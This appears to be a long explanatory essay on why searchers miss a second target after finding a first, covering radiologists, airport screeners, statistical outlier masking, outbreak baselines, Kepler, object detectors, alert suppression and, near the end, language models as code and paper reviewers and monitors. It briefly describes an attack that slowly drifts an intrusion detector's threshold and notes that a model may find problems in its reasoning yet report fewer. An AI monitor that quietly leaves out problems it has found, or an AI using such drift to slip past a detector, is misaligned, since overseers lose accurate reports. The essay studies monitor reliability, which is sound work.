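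These shares apply only to patients who have another abnormality. If a third of all missed lesions were in such patients, the effect would account for roughly 3% to 11% of all misses. The proportion of patients with more than one lesion varies widely, even within one disease. *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports estimates from 6% to 60% for the share of breast cancers that form more than one tumor in the breast. At the upper end of that range, the effect could cause a substantial share of missed tumors, but it can cause very few in examinations where second abnormalities are rare.

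## What security screeners miss after a first threat

Like radiologists, airport screeners look for several kinds of target in one X-ray image. A radiologist's report is often the final assessment of an image, but a screener who flags a bag sends it to colleagues who can open it and may find a second item that she missed.

### A few seconds per bag

A screener decides from the X-ray image whether a bag is harmless or needs a second, closer search. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* lists several reasons why this is hard: few bags contain anything prohibited, some items are much harder to see than others, screeners don't know which items to expect, and a bag may contain more than one. At peak times, screeners sometimes have only a few seconds per bag, according to *A Contraband Detection Scheme in X-ray Security Images*. In *Visual search behavior and performance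 in luggage screening*, people under high time pressure were less accurate and searched less of the image before clearing bags that had no target.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* distinguishes threats, such as guns and explosives, from items prohibited for other reasons, such as liquids. The United States banned liquids and gels from flights in 2006, which gave screeners many new targets that are easy to spot. Stephen Mitroff's group at Duke University began studying the effect outside medicine soon afterward, according to Innovations Report's *Contraband could hide in plain sight*. The group's example of a water bottle and a box cutter was only a guess about airports, because Fleck and colleagues did not test anyone on luggage.

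Real threats are so rare that screeners seldom find out how well they are doing. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and lets managers measure their performance.

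### What happens to a flagged bag

The closer search typically consists of a test for traces of explosives and a hand search. In Cain and colleagues' slightly different 2014 account of American practice, an officer removes the suspicious item and X-rays the bag again.

These procedures matter more than they may seem to. Suppose a screener finds 80% of box cutters when there is nothing else to find in the bag, but only 60% after she has found a water bottle. The share of cutters that get past the checkpoint then depends on what officers do about the bottle:

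| What officers do after she finds the bottle | Box cutters that get through |
|---|---|
| Remove the bottle and release the bag | 40% |
| Remove the bottle and X-ray the bag again | 8% to 20% |
| Search the whole bag by hand and find 90% of what she missed | 4% |

The second row is a range because her second look may or may not be independent of her first. If it is, she finds 80% of the cutters she missed the first time, and 8% get through. If some cutters are so hard to see that she would miss them every time, up to 20% get through.

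Without a bottle in the bag, 20% of cutters get through, so the bottle helps a smuggler only if officers take it out and let the bag go. That could happen because a bottle shows up clearly on the X-ray and an officer can reach in for it without disturbing anything else. A suspected gun presumably leads to a more thorough search, so missing a second item after a gun should usually do less harm than missing one after a bottle. It can still endanger an officer who opens the bag expecting a gun but not a bomb.

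Threat image projection creates a problem similar to the one with the bottle. When the software reveals that the gun was fake, the screener has nothing to remove and no obvious reason to open the bag. If finding the fake gun made the screener miss a real knife, the knife gets through the checkpoint. Cain and colleagues therefore recommend that officers X-ray these bags again.

### Does a second X-ray help?

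Cain and colleagues tested the idea of a second pass using displays of Ts and Ls. As soon as someone clicked on a T, the display disappeared and later came back without that T. It came back after half a second for one group and after three to five other displays for the other groups, much as other bags might pass through the scanner before an officer reruns the first one. The last group were officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints, who took part during working hours at Raleigh-Durham airport.

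| Who searched | When the display came back | Faint Ts found when alone | Faint Ts found after a dark one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people from Duke | After half a second | 59.6% | 50.4% |
| 58 people from Duke | Three to five displays later | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| 29 TSA officers | Three to five displays later | 60.5% | 63.4% |

The nine-point loss disappeared with a longer break, even when people knew that displays would come back and could recognize them by a background photograph. Cain and colleagues conclude that the intervening searches clear the found T from working memory.

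Part of the improvement may instead come from the scoring. The traditional score exaggerates people's loss when they resume the same search. By a rough calculation with Becker's formula, this bias accounts for about four of the nine points. After a longer break people start a new search, so the bias should mostly vanish whether or not finding the dark T did any harm.

Officers found at least as many faint Ts on a second pass as when a faint T was alone, and for an airport that result matters more than the reason for it. The officers still missed more than a third of those Ts, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to about three points. The experiment didn't test officers on displays that came back immediately, so it doesn't show how much the break helped.

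The displays also differed from luggage in how often a second target appeared. Two-thirds of those with a dark T also contained a faint one, so people had good reason to search again carefully. If second items are rare at a checkpoint, an officer may only glance at the second image. Cain and colleagues advise testing the method on realistic images before changing any policy.

### Officers compared with students

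TSA officers search more slowly than students and, at least for single targets, more accurately. Duke University (2013) reported that students were right 82% of the time and averaged 3.86 seconds per display, while two groups of officers were right 87% and 88% of the time and took more than six seconds. The extra time could account for the extra accuracy. The officers' search times also varied less, and Duke Today (2013) quotes Mitroff as recommending that screeners learn to search in a consistent pattern. The researchers had not yet measured whether this training helps.

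Despite their care, security officers missed second targets. Biggs describes a 2014 experiment in which he and Mitroff compared 72 officers with 103 people from Duke on displays containing up to two target Ts. Both groups were less likely to find a T after finding one, and this drop was significantly larger among the officers.

The experiment is better evidence that officers are susceptible to missing a second target than that experience makes them more susceptible. When Biggs rescored the data in four ways, the difference between the groups was significant in only three. The officers also found the faint T first more often than the other group did (in about 17% of cases, compared with 14%), so the traditional score exaggerates their loss more than the other group's. If people find 60% of faint Ts and 90% of dark ones, this difference alone would make the officers look about two points worse.

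What people expected to find may have contributed to the effect in both groups. Only 24% of the displays with a dark T also had a faint one, so people who found a dark T had much less reason to keep looking than people in the second-pass experiments did.

Another experiment suggests that officers and students respond differently after finding a first target. Biggs and Mitroff (2015), in *Differences in multiple‐target visual search performance between non‐professional and professional searchers*, asked both groups to classify displays as safe or dangerous. Under one rule, a single target made a display dangerous, so a second could not change the answer. Under the other, a display was dangerous only if it had two targets.

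Students missed a second target more often under the first rule, when finding it made no difference, as we would expect if people stop searching once further search has little value. Officers missed it more often under the second rule, when missing it meant calling a dangerous display safe.

The first rule is closer to an officer's job, where one prohibited item is enough to flag a bag. Officers may have kept searching under that rule out of habit. The other rule treats a single find as harmless, which may have confused them. Whatever the reason, students' behavior seems to be a poor guide to how officers respond when the value of a second find changes.

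### Waiting for an electric shock

Screeners work in front of queues of impatient travelers, and Mitroff's group wondered whether the resulting anxiety makes them miss more. In *Anticipatory Anxiety Hinders Detection of a Second Target in Dual-Target Search* (2011), Cain, Dunsmoor, LaBar and Mitroff tested this on a dozen students, not screeners, who searched displays with up to two targets. According to Duke Today's *Anxious Searchers Miss Multiple Targets* (2011), the students knew that on half the trials they might get an unpleasant but painless shock, however well they did, and that on the other half they might hear a harmless tone. The researchers analyzed only trials without a shock, so they measured the effect of waiting for a shock rather than receiving one.

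The threat made no difference when a display had one target, but it made students more likely to miss the second of two. They spent as long on each display as they did without the threat, so they do not seem to have been rushing. The threat's effect also depended on how anxious they were before the experiment.

This is a small study, and an unpredictable shock is not much like a queue. A queue also gives screeners a reason to work faster, so it could affect them in ways that the experiment did not capture. The researchers had not yet tested baggage screeners but planned to do so next, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Anxiety can impair ability to find objects, study shows* (2011). A later paper, *High task demand in dual-target paradigm redirects experimentally increased anxiety*, describes the evidence on anxiety and attention as mixed and cites an experiment in which the threat of shocks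 made people search more efficiently.

### After a pistol or a hip flask

Unlike these experiments, the phone game Airport Scanner uses pictures of luggage, with up to three prohibited items and 20 permitted ones in each bag. Players were more likely to miss an item after finding another, especially if the two were of different kinds. Some of the data also bear on whether a harmless first find distracts players as much as a weapon does.

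Biggs measured how often players who had found a pistol or a hip flask also found another item in the same bag, using 21 items unrelated to the first. Their hit rates were 18.9 percentage points lower after a pistol and 17.4 points lower after a flask than when the same items appeared alone. Finding a flask therefore seems to reduce detection of a second item almost as much as finding a pistol, although a flask is much less likely to make airport officers search the whole bag.

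The scoring makes this comparison less certain. Players found 95% of lone pistols but only 67% of lone hip flasks, so they probably found the other item first more often in bags with a flask than in bags with a pistol. If so, the traditional score would exaggerate the loss after a flask more than the loss after a pistol.

Players of the game also have the same reason to keep searching whether they find a flask or a pistol, whereas an officer who finds a pistol knows that a colleague will probably empty the bag. The game's data are useful for comparing many kinds of item, which a laboratory experiment with a few dozen people can't easily do, but we can't use them to estimate how much officers miss.

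### What nobody has measured at a checkpoint

There seems to be no published estimate of how often screeners at real checkpoints miss an item because they found another one first. Confiscation records would not provide one, since they leave out the items that got through.

Covert tests show that screeners miss items, but not why. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that American screeners failed 95% of such tests in 2015, and suggests subsequent search misses as a possible factor. These misses could explain only a small share of the failures unless most of the testers' bags also contained something else for screeners to find. And if screeners miss nearly all test items even when there is nothing else to find, finding something first can't raise the miss rate much. To measure the effect, testers would have to carry the same hidden item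 through security many times, sometimes with a water bottle and sometimes without.

Standard tests of screeners don't measure what they miss after a first find, because researchers usually design them to answer other questions. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports an experiment in which 124 working screeners examined 128 images of real bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. The items were guns, knives, bombs and explosive material, so the task was much closer to the job than a search for Ts. But the researchers added at most one item to each bag, so the experiment couldn't test whether finding one makes screeners miss another.

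*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* tested an automated aid and found no evidence that people relied on it more under time pressure. The study did not aim to test whether people who accept the aid's warning about one item then overlook another.

Threat image projection could provide the missing data without using real weapons. The software could add the same fake knife to X-ray images of many bags chosen at random, some of which contain a water bottle. If screeners find the knife less often in bags with a bottle than in equally cluttered bags without one, the bottle is probably the cause. The system would also have to record which item the screener reported first, to show whether the misses come from finding the bottle or just from its presence.

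## Outlier tests, alarms and image classifiers

Unlike a human screener, a program cannot feel satisfied or run short of attention. Consider a bank's fraud detector that gives each card payment a score from 0 to 1 and flags any payment above 0.7. It flags one payment at 0.97 and the next at 0.80. The second would have scored the same if the first had been legitimate. Finding the first fraud changes nothing in this detector, so it cannot make the detector miss the second.

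The argument is sound for a detector like this one. Such a detector is also easier to test than a person, because a fixed program gives the same item the same score every time, while people miss targets partly at random. If a tester removes one target and the score for another changes, the removal must have caused the change.

But the argument assumes that the score depends only on the payment itself, that the program reports every payment with a high enough score, and that no item contains more than one target. Many monitors violate at least one of these assumptions.

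### Outliers that hide other outliers

An outlier test compares each value with the rest of the data, so its result for one value depends on the others. Suppose a sensor sends 20 readings, and a program flags any reading more than three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the values spread) from their mean. If 19 readings are 0 and one is 1,000, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 224. The high reading is 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so the program flags it.

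If two readings are 1,000, the mean rises to 100 and the standard deviation to 308. Each high reading is then only 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the program flags neither. Two readings of a million would also be 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, because the standard deviation grows with them.

This is statistical masking, and it also happens with less extreme numbers. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works through 54 values that Rosner published in 1983. Most are between 1 and 4, and the three largest are 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. The test takes the value farthest from the mean and divides its distance by the standard deviation:

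R = max |xᵢ − x̄| / s

If R exceeds a critical value, the test declares an outlier. The critical values here are for a 5% significance level. The procedure then removes the most extreme value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats the test:

| Values left | Mean | Standard deviation | Most extreme value | R | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 2.32 | 1.18 | 6.01 | 3.119 | 3.159 |
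| 53 | 2.25 | 1.08 | 5.42 | 2.943 | 3.151 |
| 52 | 2.19 | 0.99 | 5.34 | 3.179 | 3.144 |

A test for one outlier finds none, because R is 3.119, below its critical value of 3.159. An analyst who repeated that test until it found no outlier would therefore stop at once. The generalized version continues up to a preset limit, ten values in this example. It then finds the last step at which R exceeded its critical value and counts every value up to that step as an outlier. Here that is the third step, so three values count as outliers, including the first two, for which R did not exceed the critical value.

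With all 54 values present, 5.34 is only 2.55 standard deviations from the mean. Removing the two larger values raises this to 3.18, so their presence made 5.34 harder to detect. If the one-outlier test had found and removed 6.01, the remaining outliers would have become easier to detect.

The results in this example depend on the significance level. At 10%, repeating the one-outlier test finds 6.01 but stops before finding the other two. At 1%, even the generalized test finds nothing. Both tests also assume that ordinary values follow a bell curve, and NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* notes that these data may not follow one. In that case, the three "outliers" could be ordinary values from a distribution with a long upper tail.

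Another remedy is to exclude suspicious values from the benchmark used to test for outliers. In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette (2015) compared each suspicious value with a total that left out the largest few values. They tried this on data where large values are naturally common, such as losses from disasters. In their simulations, it made tests that start with the largest value and work inward about as powerful as more complicated tests that set the largest value aside at the start. The analyst has to choose how many values to exclude, because excluding too few leaves some masking and excluding too many wastes data.

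Masking was worst in these simulations when the outliers were close together, and someone who wants to avoid detection can produce such outliers deliberately. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) describes an attack on intrusion detectors that keep updating their model of normal traffic. The attacker sends slightly unusual traffic that stays within the permitted range until the detector's threshold has moved far enough to let the real attack through. Because the detector raises no alarm before it misses the attack, an earlier detection cannot have caused the miss.

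### Old outbreaks in the baseline

Masking can also happen across time. Health agencies detect outbreaks by comparing the latest number of cases with a baseline of past numbers, so an earlier outbreak that raised the baseline can hide a new one.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) describes several such methods. The simplest comes from the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses. This method raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven counts.

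Suppose the last seven counts were 10, 12, 9, 11, 10, 8 and 10. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 1.3, so a count of 14 is enough to trigger an alarm. An outbreak then produces a count of 30, and the alarm goes off. When that 30 replaces the oldest count in the baseline, the mean rises to 12.9, the standard deviation to 7.7, and the threshold to almost 36. If the next count is also 30, there is no alarm.

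The 30 stays in the baseline for the next seven counts. Another version of EARS leaves the two most recent counts out of the baseline. This keeps the threshold low for two counts after an outbreak begins, but then the 30 enters the baseline. In both versions, the threshold rises whether or not the first outbreak set off an alarm.

British agencies have long used a method by the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues that reduces this problem. It calculates an expected count and an alarm threshold from comparable weeks in earlier years. Earlier weeks with unusually high counts get less weight, so an old outbreak raises the threshold less. The method identifies these weeks by their standardized residual, which is roughly how many standard deviations a count is above the model's expected count. The original version reduced the weight of any week with a residual above 1.

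A cut-off of 1 affects many ordinary weeks. If counts follow a bell curve, about 16% of them are more than one standard deviation above average even without an outbreak. Reducing their weight makes normal variation look smaller than it is, which lowers the threshold and causes false alarms.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the system ignores every week above the cut-off instead of just giving it less weight. A threshold meant to cause a false alarm in 0.5% of ordinary weeks would then cause one in about 4% of them. With a cut-off of 2.58, the rate would be only about 0.6%. The British system checks more than 3,300 organisms every week, so a rate of 0.5% could mean about 16 false alarms a week, and a rate of 4% about 130.

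Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, tested the original method on real and simulated data and found that it did raise too many false alarms. They blamed excessive down-weighting and a baseline with too few weeks. In epysurv, a software package for outbreak detection, the method's recommended cut-off is now 2.58, and its baseline now leaves out the latest 26 weeks, presumably so that an ongoing outbreak cannot raise its own threshold.

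Noufaily, Enki and colleagues also tried reducing the weight of past weeks that had set off an alarm. With this rule, detecting one outbreak makes the next easier to detect, which is the opposite of a subsequent search miss. The weeks of a missed outbreak keep their full weight and can hide a later one. The rule worked about as well as the one based on residuals.

### Planets lost after a first planet

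Removing one detected target from the data can also destroy evidence of others. The Kepler space telescope looked for planets by measuring the light of about 200,000 stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, once per orbit, the star dims slightly. Kepler's software usually finds the strongest series of dips first, then deletes the data around each dip and searches what is left.

The software has to delete the strong signal because it would otherwise interfere with the search for weaker ones. But each deleted stretch is three times as long as the dip and may contain part of another planet's signal. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) describes a plan to test whether the order of detection and removal affected what the software found.

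Zink, Christiansen and Hansen (2019), in *Accounting for Incompleteness due to Transit Multiplicity in Kepler Planet Occurrence Rates*, reported such a test. They used an experiment in which Christiansen had added one artificial planet to the data for each star, including stars whose data already contained a signal. The software recovered these shares of the artificial planets with strong signals, according to curves that Zink and colleagues fitted to the results:

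| Length of orbit | Artificial planet detected first | Detected after another signal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 days | 98% | 93% |
| 200 to 500 days | 91% | 75% |

The loss is probably greater for planets with long orbits because they cause few dips. Kepler observed for about three and a half years, during which a planet with a 400-day orbit would pass in front of its star three or four times. The software requires at least three dips, so losing even one could hide the planet.

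The software also deletes data around false alarms, so a false alarm can hide a real planet too. Similarly, a radiologist who mistakes normal tissue for a tumor may then miss a real one.

The software can also lose a planet without finding something else first. Another step removes regular variations in a star's brightness, and it sometimes removes the dips as well. In Christiansen's experiment, adding the artificial planets made the software lose 61 candidate planets that it had found before. This step had been active in 21 of those cases, and in ten of those 21 the software found neither the old candidate nor the artificial planet. Those ten must be presence effects, because there was no other find to cause the loss. Another 39 of the lost candidates were so marginal that any small change in the data might have hidden them.

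The table also compares different stars. Most of the existing signals turned out to be false, and stars that produce false signals may have noisier data, which would make an added planet harder to find even without the deletions. Still, the deletions could plausibly make the software miss later signals after a first find, even though it has no expectations and doesn't get tired.

### Detected and then discarded

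A program can also detect a target and fail to report it. Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image, do this routinely. They often propose several boxes for the same object, and usually remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. The *nms* function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

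Suppose two people stand close together in a photograph. The detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall around each of them, and the boxes' left edges are 25 pixels apart. The person on the left scores 0.95 and the person on the right 0.90. The boxes share 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 125 × 200 = 25,000, so their IoU is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the program deletes the box around the person on the right, although it would have reported her if she had been alone.

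Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep her box. But if the detector had also drawn a duplicate box around the person on the left, with an IoU of 0.65, the program would keep that one too and report a person who isn't there.

If the detector had overlooked the person on the left, it would have reported the one on the right. A high-scoring false alarm, such as a box around a coat stand, could also remove a real person's box. And because PyTorch's function uses only boxes and scores, a programmer who runs it on every kind of object at once could lose the detection of a box cutter that overlaps a water bottle.

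Other programs stop at the first find, as the satisfaction theory supposes people do. The antivirus program ClamAV looks for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. According to *clamd.conf*, the manual for ClamAV's settings, a signature match ends the scan. ClamAV also has looser rules, called heuristics, such as those for detecting phishing messages. By default, it keeps scanning after a heuristic match, so if an archive contains both a suspected phishing message and known malware, it reports the malware. An administrator can save computing time by making heuristic matches end the scan too, but ClamAV may then stop at the suspected phishing message and miss the known malware.

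Stopping early does no harm if the user deletes the whole archive, but it can if the user removes only the item ClamAV named and opens the rest. The scanner can still detect any other malicious item in the archive. Debian's manual lists a command, ALLMATCHSCAN, that continues scanning within a file after a match.

Alarm systems often detect later events but hold back the notifications. Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic for attacks, can limit how often a rule raises an alert. One example in Suricata's *Thresholding Keywords* allows one alert per computer every three minutes. Another raises an alert for the 1st, 10th and 100th matching packets of data, and so on. If the rule also blocks traffic, Suricata blocks every matching packet, including those that raise no alert, so it still detects them.

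An alert can also silence alerts of other kinds. Prometheus' Alertmanager, which sends notifications about computer systems, can mute all other alerts about a group of servers while an alert that the whole group is unreachable is active. This makes sense when hundreds of alerts have the same cause, but it also mutes alerts with other causes.

In an example from Grafana's *Configure inhibition rules*, an active critical alert mutes all warnings from the same part of a system. Suppose a database fails, and then an unrelated disk in the same part of the system starts to fill up. Engineers will not hear about the disk until the database alert ends, by which time the disk may be full. If the rule's author forgets to limit it to one part of the system, any critical alert mutes warnings across the whole system. Grafana cautions that such rules can silently suppress alerts and make problems harder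 to notice.

Radiation detectors can miss events because the equipment needs a short time after each one before it can record another. According to Oncology Medical Physics' *Detection Efficiency and Dead Time*, this "dead time" causes some loss even at low event rates, because radioactive decay is random and some events occur very close together.

Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool distinguish two models of dead time. Let n be the true number of events per second, m the number recorded, and τ the dead time in seconds. In a non-paralyzable detector, only recorded events cause dead time. The detector is therefore dead for mτ of every second and misses n × mτ events. Setting the missed events, n − m, equal to nmτ gives:

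m = n / (1 + nτ)

In a paralyzable detector, events that arrive during the dead time go unrecorded but still extend it. The detector records an event only if no other event occurred in the previous τ seconds. For random events, the chance of that is e^(−nτ), so:

m = n e^(−nτ)

With a dead time of 100 microseconds, the two models give these results:

| True events per second | Recorded, non-paralyzable | Recorded, paralyzable |
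|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 909 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
| 50,000 | 8,333 | 337 |

Recording one event causes the non-paralyzable detector to miss the next. In the paralyzable detector, even unrecorded events can hide others, so much of the loss at high rates is a presence effect. This detector's readings can also be badly misleading, because a reading of 337 events per second could mean a true rate of either about 349 or 50,000.

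Physicists who know the dead time and the type of detector can often correct the total count, although they cannot tell which events the detector missed. A corrected total is enough for measuring radiation but would not be enough for a monitor that has to identify each anomaly.

### Several findings on one film

Chest films often contain several abnormalities. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* counted 698 visible abnormalities in 441 patients, using CT scans to confirm them. A typical image classifier processes the whole film at once and scores all kinds of abnormality together, so no first find can affect later ones. However, the presence of one abnormality can still change the score for another.

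The clearest example is a classifier that has to divide 100% among its possible answers. It usually adds up the evidence for each answer, raises *e* to that power, and divides the result by the total for all the answers. Suppose the evidence is 3 for a fracture and 0 for both a nodule and a normal film. The fracture gets e³ / (e³ + 1 + 1), or 91%. If an obvious nodule raises the evidence for a nodule to 4, the fracture's share drops to 27%, although the evidence for a fracture has not changed.

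Medical classifiers can avoid this by scoring each abnormality separately, so that a film can score 90% for both. But they still calculate these scores from the same image, and the number of abnormalities does seem to matter. In a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Louis Plesner says that AI tools performed worse on films with multiple findings. His team had tested four commercial tools on films from 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals. The decline showed up in false alarms, with these ranges across the tools:

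| Finding | False-alarm rate, films with no findings or one | False-alarm rate, films with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 4–15% | 31–73% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0–1% | 1–4% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0–5% | 8–35% |

When a film contained several findings, the tools reported more things that were not there. In Berbaum's 2015 study, by contrast, adding a nodule led human readers to make fewer false reports of other abnormalities.

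The most likely reason is that abnormalities resemble or overlap one another. Airspace disease, fluid around the lung and collapsed lung tissue can all appear as white areas, so a classifier may mistake one for another. Air around the lung looks dark, and the tools' false alarms for it rose least. Overlap can also cause misses, since fluid may hide a patch of airspace disease. A radiologist would have trouble then too, because the information is missing from the film.

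Another possible reason is that the classifier has learned which abnormalities occur together. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* describes a tool, Annalise.ai, that can raise or lower the likelihood it assigns to one finding based on the others.

Suppose 10% of all films show airspace disease, but 30% of films with pleural effusion do. A faint shadow that would give a 15% chance of airspace disease on an average film gives about a 40% chance when there is also an effusion. If the tool reports anything above 30%, it reports the shadow only when there is an effusion. The same reasoning can cause misses. If an abnormality normally appears on 10% of films but on only 3% of those with a certain other finding, that finding would reduce a 60% chance of the abnormality to about 30%.

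Adjustments like these improve accuracy on average if the patterns in the training data also hold in the patients. They may not, because many classifiers learn from radiologists' reports. *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020) describes a program that searches the text of CT reports for 83 abnormalities and converts the results into training labels. If a radiologist misses a second abnormality, or sees it and leaves it out, the label for that abnormality will usually be wrong.

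A classifier trained on radiologists' reports could learn their tendency to miss one abnormality when another is present. To best predict the readers' reports in Berbaum's 2015 study, a classifier would give the same faint abnormality a score of about 35% when it is alone and 29% when there is also a nodule. With a threshold of 32%, it would report the abnormality only in the film without the nodule. This would be a presence effect in the classifier, though it might have come from what the radiologists did after finding the nodule.

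Labels of this kind cannot easily explain the Danish result, because they should make a classifier less likely to report additional findings, whereas the tools' false alarms increased. Similar appearance and learned associations both fit it better. However, patients with four or more findings are usually sicker than patients with one, and their films may be harder to read for other reasons.

*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* tested two commercial AI systems on chest CT scans of 102 patients with a total of 353 nodules or masses. The systems found 80% and 89% of them, and did worse in patients with multiple nodules. Two radiologists found 90% and 94%, and their misses had more to do with how a nodule looked, especially if it was faint and hazy.

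The AI systems therefore had more trouble with multiple targets than the radiologists did, contrary to the immunity argument. But two radiologists are too few to show that people had no such trouble. The study also compared different nodules in different patients. Nodules that occur in groups may be smaller or closer together, and a system that merges neighboring detections may delete some as duplicates. We can't tell from the result which of these happened.

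Overall accuracy is even less informative. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, an AI tool found 96.9% of 600 findings on 500 films, while two radiologists found 80.6% and 82.9%. The tool had a false-alarm rate of about 36%, compared with 7% and 5% for the radiologists. Its threshold was so low that an abnormality could lose much of its score because another was present and still be reported. The tool might miss that abnormality if a hospital raised the threshold to reduce false alarms.

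Individual films also can't show whether one finding makes a tool miss another. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* includes a film from a patient with broken ribs and a lung nodule. Two tools found the fractures. One also flagged the nodule, while the other wrongly reported air around the lung. Testing whether the fractures affected the other results would require running the tools on a version of the same film without the fractures.

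Researchers could do that with the four-version test, by digitally adding and removing abnormalities on thousands of films. If a nodule lowers the score for a fracture only when the two are close together, the likely cause is overlap or the deletion of duplicates. If a nodule on the opposite side of the chest also lowers the score, the classifier has probably learned an association between them. To find out whether that association came from the patients or from what radiologists tend to write, researchers could train one copy of the classifier on labels from radiologists' reports and another on labels confirmed by CT.

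## Language models as reviewers and monitors

Unlike an image classifier that scores every abnormality at once, a language model lists its findings one by one, so an earlier finding could influence a later one.

### How one finding could affect the next

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given its instructions, the document and everything it has written so far. One of these tokens ends the answer. An ordinary model has no separate rule for when to stop reporting, so its list of anomalies ends when it produces that token.

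Suppose a model reviews a contract with four errors, each of which it would always report if that error were the only one. After each finding, the model has a 20% chance of ending its list. It reports one error every time, a second 80% of the time, a third 64% and a fourth 51%. Its average recall is 74%, and it misses errors only because it stops too soon.

A first finding could also help a model find later errors, since documents with one careless mistake often contain others, and the model may have learned this from its training text. Or the effect could depend on the kind of error. For example, a model that has just reported a wrong date might become more likely to report other wrong dates and less likely to report a missing signature.

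The order of the list may also differ from the order in which the model found the errors, because the model processes the whole document before it writes the first finding. Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Such a model might note five problems in its reasoning and list only three. Someone who sees only the list can't tell whether the model missed the other two or left them out.

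### Code with one flaw or nine

The largest apparent effect comes from computer code. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, started with 1,000 real files in each of four programming languages. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrite each file to contain 1, 3, 5 or 9 security flaws from a standard list of 25 types. Five models then had to name every type of flaw in each file. The best model overall, Llama-3.3-70B, had this recall:

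| Flaws per file | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 82% | 93% | 51% |
| 3 | 62% | 44% | 61% | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| 9 | 46% | 45% | 43% | 59% |

In C, Llama named an average of 0.9, 1.9, 2.7 and 4.2 flaws as the number in the file increased to nine. It therefore did not stop at a fixed number such as two or three, although Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as "giving up" after finding a few flaws. Llama could still have had a small chance of stopping after each find, as in the contract example. That would be harder to reconcile with the Python results, where its recall was higher with nine flaws than with one.

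Some of the flaws may never have been planted, because Qwen had to add up to nine to a file while keeping the code working and the flaws subtle, and the paper describes no check that it succeeded. If Qwen planted the first flaw in 94% of files but each additional flaw only 40% of the time, a perfect reviewer's recall would appear to be 94%, 58%, 51% and 46% as the number of requested flaws rose, which is close to Llama's results in C. Even if Qwen planted every flaw, a file suited to one kind of flaw may not suit eight others, so the extra flaws may have been harder to recognize.

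The figures have other oddities. In 78 of the 80 test conditions, at least 97% of the flaws a model reported were planted ones. Pushkar and colleagues warn that real bugs in the original files would count as false alarms, so it is surprising that the models reported almost none. The results for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B are also identical in Python and C to four decimal places, presumably because of a copying mistake.

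The experiment also can't show whether finding one flaw makes a model miss another, because the models listed only flaw types, without locations, and the analysis ignored the order of the list. There are no results for unaltered files, so we can't tell whether the models became more cautious. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Medical reports and business documents

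Another comparison of one error with several gave the opposite result. In *CorBenchX*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2025) put mistakes, such as "right" for "left", into chest X-ray reports. About 24,000 reports had one mistake and about 2,200 had two or three. Nine models had to identify the type of mistake and correct it. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest average recall in both cases, with 50.6% for single mistakes and 58.0% for multiple ones.

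That does not show that finding one mistake helps a model find the next. There were only five types of mistake, so a model that guesses a type at random is right 20% of the time when a report contains one mistake, but 40% of the time when it contains two of different types. The two sets also used different reports.

Corrections scored lower when reports had several mistakes, but Zou and colleagues based the score mainly on how closely the corrected report matched the original. A report with three mistakes starts out further from the original than a report with one. o4-mini's score fell especially far because it rephrased whole reports, which lowers the match even if the new wording is correct.

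*Large Language Models for Analyzing Enterprise Architecture Debt in Unstructured Documentation* (2026) tested two models on finding design problems in business documents and reports that they missed some problems, especially in documents that contained several. This was not a controlled comparison, and a document with more problems offers more chances to miss one. The study also found that text from one document sometimes appeared in findings about another in the same batch, which is another reason to restart a monitor for every test case.

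### Four errors in a scientific paper

Tests on newer models give less reason to think that an obvious error hides others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They made three altered copies of each paper, nearly all with four errors: a wrong number, a faulty equation, a misrepresented citation and a more general problem, such as a contradiction. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. Twelve systems reviewed the copies, including several based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

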